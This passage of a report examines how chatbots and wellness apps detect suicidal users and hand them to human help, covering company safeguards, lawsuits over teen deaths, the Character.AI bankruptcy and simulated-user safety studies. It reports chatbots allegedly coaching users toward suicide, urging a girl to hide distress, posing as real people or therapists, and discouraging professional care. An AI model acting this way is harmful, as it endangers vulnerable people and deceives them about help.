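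Once the one-touch panel has appeared, the option to contact a crisis line stays available for the rest of the conversation. This suits someone whose risk changes during a long chat better than Claude's two-hour pause does. Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026 and summarised Gemini's as redirecting high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Google now takes a different approach, designing Gemini's replies to encourage people to seek help while the panel remains available.

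Google's charitable arm also promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world increase their capacity. Google separately expanded its work with ReflexAI, which uses simulated conversations to train staff and volunteers, with $4 million in direct funding. The money should help crisis lines handle referrals from chatbots, but $10 million a year, divided among crisis lines worldwide, is unlikely to transform any large service.

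### The lawsuits against Google

The redesign came about a month after Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a Florida man. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini. Joel Gavalas alleges that two months of conversations drew his son into an imagined war, led him to scout a possible violent mission and ended with Gemini coaching him to suicide. According to CBS News, he blames Google for designing Gemini to stay in character and to treat distress as material for a story. No court has tested these allegations.

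Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint in the Gavalas wrongful death suit against Google alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered and no escalation controls were activated when the user was in danger. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". According to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*, the complaint also alleges that his account generated 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence, and that Google did not intervene.

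The 38 flags are hard to reconcile with the claim that no detection was triggered, unless the software recorded them without activating any protection. If Google is right about the referrals, the case resembles Raine's, and the number of referrals alone is a poor defence. A hotline number may also have little effect on someone who believes the story the chatbot is helping to tell.

Google had not filed its answer in court by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The new panel would have made a crisis line easier to contact, but it would not have notified anyone about him.

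Another suit against Google, filed on 4 November, involves a younger user. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the girl's lawyers, describes the complaint. It alleges that the 13-year-old began using Google's AI Mode, a search feature powered by Gemini, on a school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. It also alleges that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert. These allegations are also untested. If they are accurate, the software had no way to alert her family and school, who were in a position to help.

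### How the three compare

The table sets out what the companies have disclosed about their current systems.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The model recognises risk, or monitoring software flags serious danger | The model recognises risk, or a separate classifier flags the conversation, including some fiction | Gemini recognises a possible crisis |
| Response | Supportive reply, local crisis lines and a hotline card | Supportive reply and a hotline card with crisis lines and a safety plan | Reply encouraging help, with one-touch access to a crisis line |
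| Human review | Before an alert to a parent or trusted contact | No routine review disclosed; internal procedure for outside reports | None disclosed |
| Who is notified | Linked parent of a teenager, or an adult's trusted contact | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Does the chat continue? | Yes | Yes, and the card pauses for about two hours after it appears | Yes, and access to the crisis line remains |

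On paper, ChatGPT has the most complete system, because it can involve another person when the user doesn't make contact. But for an adult who hasn't set up Trusted Contact, the three assistants offer much the same thing.

The protections also don't extend to every product that uses the same models. Trusted Contact is unavailable in voice mode and in business and education workspaces. Anthropic's protocol describes automated detection in its consumer app, so a company that builds its own chatbot on Claude can't assume its users will see the same card. The suit over AI Mode concerns a child who allegedly encountered Gemini through a search page, without looking for a chatbot.

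### Whether any of them connects users to a counsellor

In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz reported that no company they knew of passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. That still appears to be true of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Through Trusted Contact, OpenAI itself now contacts a person on an adult user's behalf, but that person is a friend or relative with no duty to respond, and OpenAI sends the message only after a review.

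Gemini's panel and Claude's card make it easier to reach a trained counsellor, but both are cold handoffs, so the user still has to start the call or chat and explain everything again. Some people will prefer that, because it lets them decide how much to disclose. Others might welcome a summary that they could read and edit before it went to the counsellor.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could contact through ChatGPT, ideally before they reached a crisis. It also planned one-click access to emergency services. Neither was among the safeguards OpenAI listed when it launched Trusted Contact nine months later.

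## Character.AI and other companion apps

Suppose the woman in the earlier example had sent her one o'clock message to a companion app character she had talked with every night for months. The app's designers would face the same detection and review problems as OpenAI or Google, plus some caused by the character.

Character.AI offers millions of characters, almost all of them created by users, according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). Some of these characters, such as a medieval queen, have no natural way to mention 988. If the app drops the role to show a phone number, the user may feel that the friend they were confiding in has gone. If the character recommends a counsellor while staying in role, the user may take it as part of the story. Role-play also makes suicide risk harder to detect. When a user playing a doomed prince writes about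 death, it may only be part of the story, or the user may be expressing their own suicidal thoughts through the character.

The user's attachment to the character also makes handoff harder. People may confide in a character because they feel unable to tell anyone else, so a suggestion to talk to someone else can feel like rejection. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that chatbots in some publicised cases seemed to put the specialness of the relationship "over the person staying alive".

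Cutting the user off may also be dangerous. A New York family suing Character.AI says their 14-year-old daughter attempted suicide after her mother ended her access to the app, and that the girl had written that the bots made her feel loved. This is one untested allegation, and she may have had other reasons, but it is consistent with Saltz and Leibowicz's warning against cutting people off in a crisis.

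### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He died on 28 February 2024. His mother alleges in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) that he talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them, Daenerys.

According to the complaint, he told Daenerys that he was thinking of suicide, and the character repeatedly brought the subject up. It asked whether he had a plan. When he said that he was considering something but had doubts, the character allegedly replied that this was no reason to hold back. But ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* notes that elsewhere the character told him not to even consider suicide.

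A crisis counsellor would also have asked about a plan, but would have used the answer to decide what to do next. Character.AI seems to have done nothing with the answer. Garcia alleges that the company neither offered her son help nor told his parents.

His parents had noticed that he was withdrawn and were already trying to get him help. He saw a therapist five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know that he used Character.AI. As with Sophie Rottenberg, his chatbot conversations contained information that his therapist needed.

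On 23 February his parents took his phone away after he got into trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about Daenerys. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he was coming home to it. The complaint says the character encouraged him and he died moments later. A detector that looked only for words about self-harm would have missed his last message, much as OpenAI's software allegedly missed the danger in Adam Raine's last image.

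### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, less than three months after she began talking to a Character.AI character called Hero. Her parents sued in September 2025. The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of her chats, so the lawsuit isn't the only public source for what Hero wrote.

She told Hero plainly that she had lost hope and was going to write a suicide note. Hero asked her to stop thinking that way and said they would work through it together. Its tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker. But it suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and it advised her to go when her mother arranged an appointment with a therapist. She died about a week before the appointment.

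Hero's advice about the therapist was close to a referral, and arguably better than a hotline number, because the user already had an appointment. It failed because nobody who could have acted sooner knew how urgent the danger was. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, might have brought the appointment forward or taken her to hospital, but she didn't learn about the chats until 2025. She told the newspaper that her daughter had "needed a human to know".

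The lawsuit alleges that Character.AI did not point the girl to resources, tell her parents, report her plan to the authorities or stop the chat. It also alleges that the app weakened her ties to her family, but this is much harder to establish from a transcript in which the character recommends talking to other people. CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* reports that the company offered its sympathies and said it invested "tremendous resources" in safety.

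Montoya wants Character.AI to have a person intervene whenever a user mentions suicide. That rule would produce many false alarms, because the app has about 20 million users and many of them write fiction. It would be more workable to have a reviewer read the conversation only when a user states an intention to kill themselves as plainly as Montoya's daughter did.

### The hotline pop-up and the limits on minors

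Character.AI had been running for about two years when it added a pop-up that directs users to 988 if they write phrases related to suicide or self-harm. It announced the feature in October 2024, the day after Garcia filed her lawsuit.

If it had existed a year earlier, Peralta would probably have seen it many times. Setzer might have seen it when he first disclosed his suicidal thoughts, but probably not on his last evening. Like Crisis Text Line's old list of 50 words, a trigger of this kind can miss users who don't use the expected terms, and role-play gives users many more ways to talk about death without using them.

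In autumn 2025 Character.AI stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The company called its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). In 2026 it outlined further measures, including closer monitoring of conversations and more help finding support for users who express suicidal thoughts.

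The ban reduces the number of children who will disclose a crisis to a character, but it does not help teenagers the company mistakes for adults. The app was rated 12+ when Setzer and Peralta downloaded it, so neither had to lie about their age. A 14-year-old who wants to use it now has an incentive to lie, and if the company believes the lie, it has no reason to look for a parent to alert.

### What the court decided in Garcia v. Character Technologies

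In May 2025 a federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's case against Character.AI's maker go ahead. The judge had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, could support her claims. Garcia attached the ruling to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her evidence to the US Senate.

Character Technologies argued that its characters' replies were speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which American law protects as speech, but had not explained why words strung together by a model express anything.

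The company also argued that the law on defective products didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. The judge treated it as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas in the chats. Her examples of design complaints included the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of reporting mechanisms. A missing route to human help looks like the same kind of design choice, though the ruling doesn't cover it.

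Garcia made two arguments that the defendants had a duty, and the judge accepted one. A hospital can be responsible for preventing a patient's suicide because it has custody of the patient, and the judge found no authority for extending this to a company that merely controlled an app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. The judge held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty, which would require the defendants to reduce the risk or take adequate precautions. An effective handoff would be an obvious precaution, but the ruling doesn't specify any.

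The judge also allowed the claim that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as licensed therapists. Both behaviors matter for handoff, because someone who believes they are already talking to a therapist has less reason to look for one. The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at her son and she was not present.

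In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it.

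The settlement spared the families a long and uncertain trial, but it meant that no court decided the questions most useful to designers, namely whether the app caused Setzer's death and whether a hotline pop-up would have been a sufficient precaution. The May 2025 ruling is an early decision by one trial court, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### How companion apps respond to simulated users in crisis

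Character.AI and Replika gave far fewer referrals than general assistants in a test that Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI published in October 2026. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each between chatbots and simulated users.

A language model simulated six people: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Their backgrounds drew on research into suicide deaths in Singapore. Each was simulated at two stages of crisis, first with suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, and then with an explicit plan. For each of eight chatbots, the dataset has ten conversations with each simulated user at each stage.

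Four of the eight chatbots came from companion apps. Three were Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader), and the fourth was Replika. The others were the general assistants Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, shaming the user or discouraging them from seeking professional care. It gave the reply one red flag for each kind it found.

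| Chatbot | Red flags per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Red flags per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more red flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI, best friend | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 14.8 | 19.7 | 86.7% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 82.5% |

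The companion chatbots averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. Grok did about as badly as the companion apps. Gemini had five or more red flags in 35.8% of its conversations, GPT-5.5 in 16.7% and Claude in 10.0%, but GPT-5.5 and Claude still had at least one in nearly half of theirs.

Companion chatbots gave a crisis resource or referral in 5.4% of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. When the user was planning suicide, the shares were 17.9% and 96.7%. Liao and colleagues judged the chatbots' replies, so a hotline card that an app displayed outside the conversation may not have counted.

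The companion chatbots also discouraged professional help more often when the user was at greater risk. They claimed to replace it, or steered the user away from it, 2.0 times per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 5.8 times with users who had a plan. Failing to mention a professional didn't count. This was the largest increase for any of the nine behaviours, but one of the less certain results, because two of the six experts who reviewed the scoring guide disagreed with its definition of this behaviour. The researchers then revised the guide.

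Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, depending on the character, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as recognising the risk only if it matched the seriousness of what the user had written. A sympathetic sentence that passed as a reply to a vague wish to die could therefore fail as a reply to a plan.

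Better recognition of risk alone wouldn't make these apps safe. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still received five or more red flags in most of them. This is a strong argument for a detector that can do more than inform the character, such as show a hotline card or replace the character's replies with safer ones.

The published transcripts show how a crisis can become part of a role-play. Character.AI's "best friend" character narrated its own reactions in the third person and worked the simulated users' plans into the story. In one conversation, a content filter interrupted at turn 18, after the user had discussed a plan at length. The character carried on as before on the next turn, and no crisis resource ever appeared. Users could easily dismiss a one-turn interruption as a glitch when it doesn't direct them to help.

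Replika hardly ever shamed the user, whereas the Character.AI therapist mocked a man who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Replika also had the fewest red flags of the four companion chatbots when the user had no plan. But its count tripled when the user had one, and it answered one user's statement of immediate intent with what amounted to an affectionate good night. A company that tested only whether its characters sounded kind would have caught the therapist's failure but missed Replika's.

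### What simulated users can't show

The study shows how often chatbots offered help, but not whether a real person would have taken it, because its users were simulated. A model playing a suicidal widow can't stop chatting and call her daughter, or feel rejected by a referral. The simulated users also followed a prescribed path of escalation, while real people might have calmed down, left or changed the subject. If so, the red-flag counts for long conversations could be too high. They could also be too low for users who have spent months with one character, since 20 turns is short by comparison.

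The labels are also uncertain because the six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide, not GPT-5.4's judgments of the conversations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge could introduce a bias linked to its maker, and OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the best performers. The simulated users came from Singapore, and some wrote in its local English, which models trained mainly on American and European text may handle less well. The three characters are also a tiny sample of the millions on Character.AI.

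None of this is likely to explain the gap in referrals. With the same simulated users and the same judge, general assistants gave a crisis resource at least five times as often as companion apps. The exact percentages are much less certain, particularly because the companies can change their products without notice.

The test also raises doubt about how well Character.AI's age limit works. The researchers gathered the conversations between May and July 2026, months after the company barred minors from open-ended chat, yet the dataset includes full conversations between the app's characters and users presented as 13 and 17. They presumably used accounts registered to adults. They kept only completed conversations, so the app may have stopped others.

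### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its users talk with characters for weeks or months, and it stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company offered these conversations for sale along with other assets.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) and Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* report. In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of the chats, saying the company had promised users never to sell their data. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never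 sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the auction, set for 1 December, included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only bidder disclosed by then had been formed a day before the company picked it.

If another company acquires the chats, it will hold conversations in which adults it has never dealt with told a character about a suicide attempt. Crisis Text Line at least removed identifying details before it shared conversations with Loris, but Character.AI's chats presumably have to stay linked to accounts so that users can continue them. Excluding minors' chats from a sale would help, but it could protect only users the company knows to be minors. If a teenager registered as an adult and confided in a character, their chats would probably still be transferred.

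The sale is also hard to reconcile with how the company treated Setzer's mother. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. People have little reason to be frank with the company's characters if it treats a suicidal user's messages as confidential business property when a parent asks for them, and as an asset when it needs money.

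That may be good for users who confide in a friend or a counsellor instead, but others will tell nobody. A buyer could limit the damage by asking users for new consent before using old chats, and by deleting the chats of those who don't reply. A buyer that took over the app would also decide what happens to the hotline pop-up and the monitoring, within any limits the court and California's companion-chatbot law impose.

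## Tessa, Wysa and other wellness apps

One of the first public failures among wellness apps involved a charity that was closing its human helpline while promoting a chatbot. Even so, handoff should be easier in wellness apps than in companion apps, because the makers of wellness apps have no fictional character to protect.

### Tessa and the helpline that closed

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, was shutting down a helpline it had run for more than 20 years. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), chief executive Liz Thompson told helpline volunteers in March that NEDA would "begin to pivot" towards AI-assisted technology, including a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa and got the kind of weight-loss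 tips that can fuel the illness. She sent NEDA screenshots, and it took the chatbot down within 24 hours. This was less than a week after the plan to replace the helpline staff became public, according to Morris's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023).

Tessa's designers had tried to make such answers impossible. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they built a rule-based program, which picks each reply from a limited set written in advance. Specialists can read everything such a program might say before anyone uses it. But in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies no specialist had seen. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it.

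The upgrade may not explain every bad answer. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said those words came from the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written them. A chatbot's crisis replies could also end up with wording its designers didn't write, so an organisation that relies on an outside company needs notice of every change and should repeat its crisis tests after each one.

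For handoff, the loss of the helpline mattered more than the diet tips, because a chatbot can only refer people to services that exist. Tens of thousands of people used NEDA's "Information and Referral Helpline" each year. Once both the helpline and Tessa were gone, NEDA pointed people to a screening tool and a map of resources, which left them to find and contact someone themselves. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection, but her March message to the volunteers is hard to reconcile with that.

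### How Wysa responds to a crisis

Wysa has more than 6 million users. Wysa's *AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis* (2024) describes two ways to start the app's crisis mode, SOS. Users can press a button on the home screen or confirm a possible crisis that the software has detected in the chat. SOS then lists local helplines, urges the user to call one and later checks whether they have. It also helps them write a safety plan and offers grounding exercises, such as controlled breathing. Adults can also use human coaches, but Wysa doesn't describe the coaches as part of the SOS sequence.

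If the woman in the earlier example were using Wysa, the confirmation question would be a quick way to rule out a false positive, but it would also make it easy for her to deny being at risk. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that one possible answer is "You misunderstood". When testers chose it, Wysa moved on to another topic without asking anything more or keeping a note for later. Because a denial may be false, Wysa could accept the correction but keep a helpline on the screen and ask again later in different words.

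Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* reports that 1,038 of 19,950 users in 99 countries, or 5.2%, had at least one crisis in a year. The software detected 82% of the recorded crises, which users then confirmed. In the other 18%, users opened SOS themselves. Despite the headline, the 82% is not the detector's sensitivity, because it excludes users whose crises the software missed and who didn't open SOS, as well as users who falsely denied a crisis when asked to confirm it.

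Only 2.4% of users then chose to call a helpline, although the app repeatedly encouraged them to. If that is a share of the people with confirmed crises, it amounts to 20 or 25 people. By contrast, 49.2% chose the safety plan and 46.6% the grounding exercises. Some users may have called a helpline later without telling the app, and some of those who chose to call may not have got through. Even so, an app that offered only a phone number would have done little for most of these users.

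It is unclear whether Wysa's safety plan protects its users. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) cites a study of 1,640 emergency patients at US veterans' hospitals. Those who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over the next six months than those who had the usual care. But the study didn't assign patients at random, and the calls came from hospital staff, whereas Wysa's users make their plan with software.

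Some deployments of Wysa include human oversight. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (2026) describes a trial within a mental health referral service, in which staff reviewed alerts that users triggered with a button and alerts that the software raised. Four users triggered the escalation themselves, and the software flagged suicidal language from one, which is too few to judge how well the arrangement works. Wysa also offers institutions a service for children and young people that includes human oversight, but the millions of people who download the ordinary app don't get this oversight.

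### What outside testers found in Wysa and Ash

Ash, a newer app from Slingshot AI, uses generative AI throughout. Knysh and Pohrebniak compared its crisis support with that of Wysa and four other apps in December 2025 and January 2026. Three psychologists scored each app on features such as how many taps it took to reach help and whether the phone numbers worked. Wysa scored highest, with 40.3 out of 65 points, and Ash came third with 25.0. None of the six apps made its crisis resources available offline.

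Most of the gap came from a 24-point category where apps earn points for covering several kinds of crisis and offering several tools for each. On hotlines, Wysa scored 6.0 out of 13 and Ash scored 5.0. Ash sends users to Find a Helpline, a directory OpenAI also uses, which shows whether each service is currently open. None of the other apps offered this. For someone in immediate danger, an open line matters more than a choice of exercises, so the total score may overstate Wysa's lead. One of the two authors works for Elomia, a rival company. The scores also measure visible features rather than how many suicidal users the software misses.

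Common Sense Media rated Wysa "Unacceptable" for teenagers after testing it between January and April 2026 with accounts that posed as teenagers. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. The findings partly conflict with the scores from the psychologists, who found two hotlines with one-tap dialling and advice on making a user's surroundings safer. Common Sense Media reports that Wysa didn't reliably provide a hotline number and that no app it reviewed gave such advice. The testers may have used different versions or taken different routes through the app. If so, whether a user sees these features may depend on what they type.

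In both tests, Wysa's safety plan was hard to retrieve. The psychologists could find it only by searching. Common Sense Media's testers wrote a plan, but the app couldn't find it when they needed it later that day. Wysa describes its SOS button as always visible, but the button is of limited use if the plan it leads to is missing.

### Apps that alert a person

Sona, another generative wellness app, has clinicians who contact users after an alert. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested this arrangement on two groups of American adults. Everyone answered a standard questionnaire item about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Any answer above "not at all" alerted the clinicians. In the July group, a classifier also checked conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts.

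| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Average time from alert to first contact attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians were about as fast as Cerebral's crisis specialists, yet they reached only 98 of the 253 people across both groups. Texting probably helped in July, when it accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts (some people were reached more than once). But the July figure also counts replies to texts and emails, while the April figure counts only phone calls, and in July the clinicians had more than one chance to reach people who triggered several alerts.

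The eleven minutes also exclude part of the wait. Sona's classifier ran only after a conversation had ended, so someone who disclosed a plan at the start of a four-hour chat would not have triggered an alert for four hours. In July, clinicians worked around the clock, but only on weekdays. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

On an outside set of test conversations, the classifier detected all 58 cases of active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 harmless conversations. These results are excellent, but the harmless group did not include ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to classify.

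Only one person turned out to be in acute danger. The clinicians had failed to reach this person after a first alert, but about a month later, after another alert, the person replied by text and described a concrete plan. A clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the police. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital.

In the April group, 48 of the 56 users who didn't answer the phone talked to Sona again, typically six times. The chatbot could have asked them when a clinician could call, or offered to bring one into the chat. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying follow-up through the chatbot, which might give users who miss a call something closer to a warm handoff.

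Seven users whom clinicians had contacted gave paid interviews. They generally found the contact reassuring but surprising, even though the app had told them it might happen. One was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to a stranger who had called unexpectedly. The people who ignored the calls might have been less positive, and others may have hidden suicidal thoughts because they knew they might be called.

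Two services for schools, Sonar and Alongside, did better in Common Sense Media's simulated crises. On Sonar, students text with human coaches, and AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside uses a chatbot that alerts school staff. In both cases, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Alongside's chatbot also told the student exactly what the counsellor would see, let them add a message and stayed in the conversation.

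Much of this depends on the school, which already has guardians' phone numbers and staff responsible for the child. A consumer app would have to ask for contacts at sign-up, as Sona did. The Alongside app also labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who trusted the label could have missed it.

### The test of 29 chatbots

In August 2025 Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland published a test of 29 chatbots, 24 intended for mental health care and five general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers based their messages on the Columbia scale and made them steadily more serious, from feeling very depressed to being about to attempt suicide. They checked whether each chatbot responded consistently and responsibly, gave the correct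 emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its limits clear.

Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that no chatbot gave an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 marginal, meaning the reply fell short but probably didn't increase the risk, and 14 inadequate. At least one chatbot replied to a statement of suicidal intent with encouragement.

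The most common error was giving a phone number for the wrong country. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country, usually the United States. According to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*, only slightly more than half gave the right number even after the researchers named the country. American users would presumably have received the right number more often, although numbers can be wrong there too. Knysh and Pohrebniak cite a survey of 302 mental health apps in which 14, with more than 3.5 million combined downloads, gave incorrect or non-working hotline details. Another app, Youper, gave the psychologists links they couldn't tap or copy.

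A maintained directory and a question about the user's location would fix most of these errors. It is harder to stop a chatbot from encouraging someone who says they are about to act. The "none of 29" result groups chatbots that needed only a better phone list with chatbots that were dangerous. The researchers used scripted messages, and Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that these may not represent what people really write. Newer models have replaced many of those the team tested.

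### Whether clinical design makes a chatbot safer

Researchers who reviewed 11 studies of chatbots in suicide care concluded that clinical design, rather than the underlying technology, determines whether a chatbot is safe and effective. They contrasted the 29 chatbots with two that did well.

One of these was Jaspr Health, a tablet app for suicidal patients in emergency departments. In a small randomised trial, patients who used it received more evidence-based care and were less agitated than those who didn't. But all of them were in hospital, so the handoff had already happened. The other was a version of GPT-4 that followed an established model of crisis intervention. It scored highly for emotional support and safety, but the reviewers had serious concerns about how representative its evaluation was.

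Two promising results are too few to establish such a general rule, particularly when the chatbots worked in different settings and the studies measured different things. Wysa is also a counterexample, because it accepted a single denial and lost a safety plan even though clinicians and psychologists manage its crisis steps. A clinical framework probably helps, but buyers should ask for evidence about the particular app.

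Common Sense Media found that both the consumer apps and the school services missed warning signs. It attributes the school services' better ratings to having people who could notice what the software missed. Whether a service has such people seems a more useful distinction than whether it was clinically designed, although Sona's results show that having clinicians on call doesn't guarantee that they will reach anyone.

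### What "not for crisis use" disclaimers achieve

Many wellness apps have long told people not to use them in a crisis. *Suicide prevention and depression apps’ suicide risk assessment and management* (2019) examined eight apps with AI chatbots. Each one began by telling users to stay away if they felt suicidal. None followed up when a tester wrote of feeling very sad and hopeless. The apps asked about suicidal thoughts and offered helplines only after a tester wrote plainly about wanting to die.

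A notice at the start can tell people what the app is for, and some may go elsewhere. But people who feel well when they sign up may be suicidal months later, when they are unlikely to remember the notice. Common Sense Media therefore tested crisis scenarios even in apps whose terms excluded them. A disclaimer may also give a company an excuse to build less crisis support. Earkick, an app marketed as a mental health companion, repeatedly disclaimed any role in crisis care, and the psychologists gave it 3.3 points out of 13 for hotlines.

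A disclaimer during the crisis is more useful. Pichowicz wants chatbots to say that they cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately. This would at least prevent false beliefs like the one ChatGPT could create by promising that a human will take over. The chatbot should then offer a warm handoff rather than just turn the user away.

### What the FDA's advisers said

How a company describes its app can also affect whether anyone regulates it. In November 2025 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met to discuss generative AI in mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices it discussed as products "intended to" diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that improve access to professionals. The chair said the meeting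 would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A company that describes its chatbot as a wellness product may fall outside the discussion, even if its users are as ill as a clinic's patients.

FDA committee members saw promise in the technology but stressed how hard it is to monitor risks such as suicidal ideation, as ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports. They also discussed how involved health care providers should be, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025). Sona's results are relevant to both points because its classifier did well on clear cases, but its clinicians struggled to reach people.

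The committee can only advise, and no binding rules had followed by May 2026. Common Sense Media wrote that month that no framework required these apps to prove they were safe or effective before reaching users. It asked regulators to set minimum standards, including a risk assessment consistent with the Columbia scale. Wysa has an FDA "breakthrough" designation for its work with adults who have chronic pain and depression, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

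No rule required a company to help its users find other support before closing an app. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed in 2025. In April 2026, Earkick and Youper, which together had reported more than 3 million users, disappeared from app stores without notice or referrals to other care. Anyone who keeps their only safety plan in such an app could lose it if the app disappears, so an app that helps people write a safety plan should also let them save or print a copy.

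## Tests of whether chatbots refer people in crisis

The Wroclaw researchers sent every chatbot the same short script. In 2026 several groups published larger tests that used whole conversations with newer models. They mostly found that chatbots recognise distress and avoid saying anything dangerous, but often leave out part of the help a clinician would offer.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

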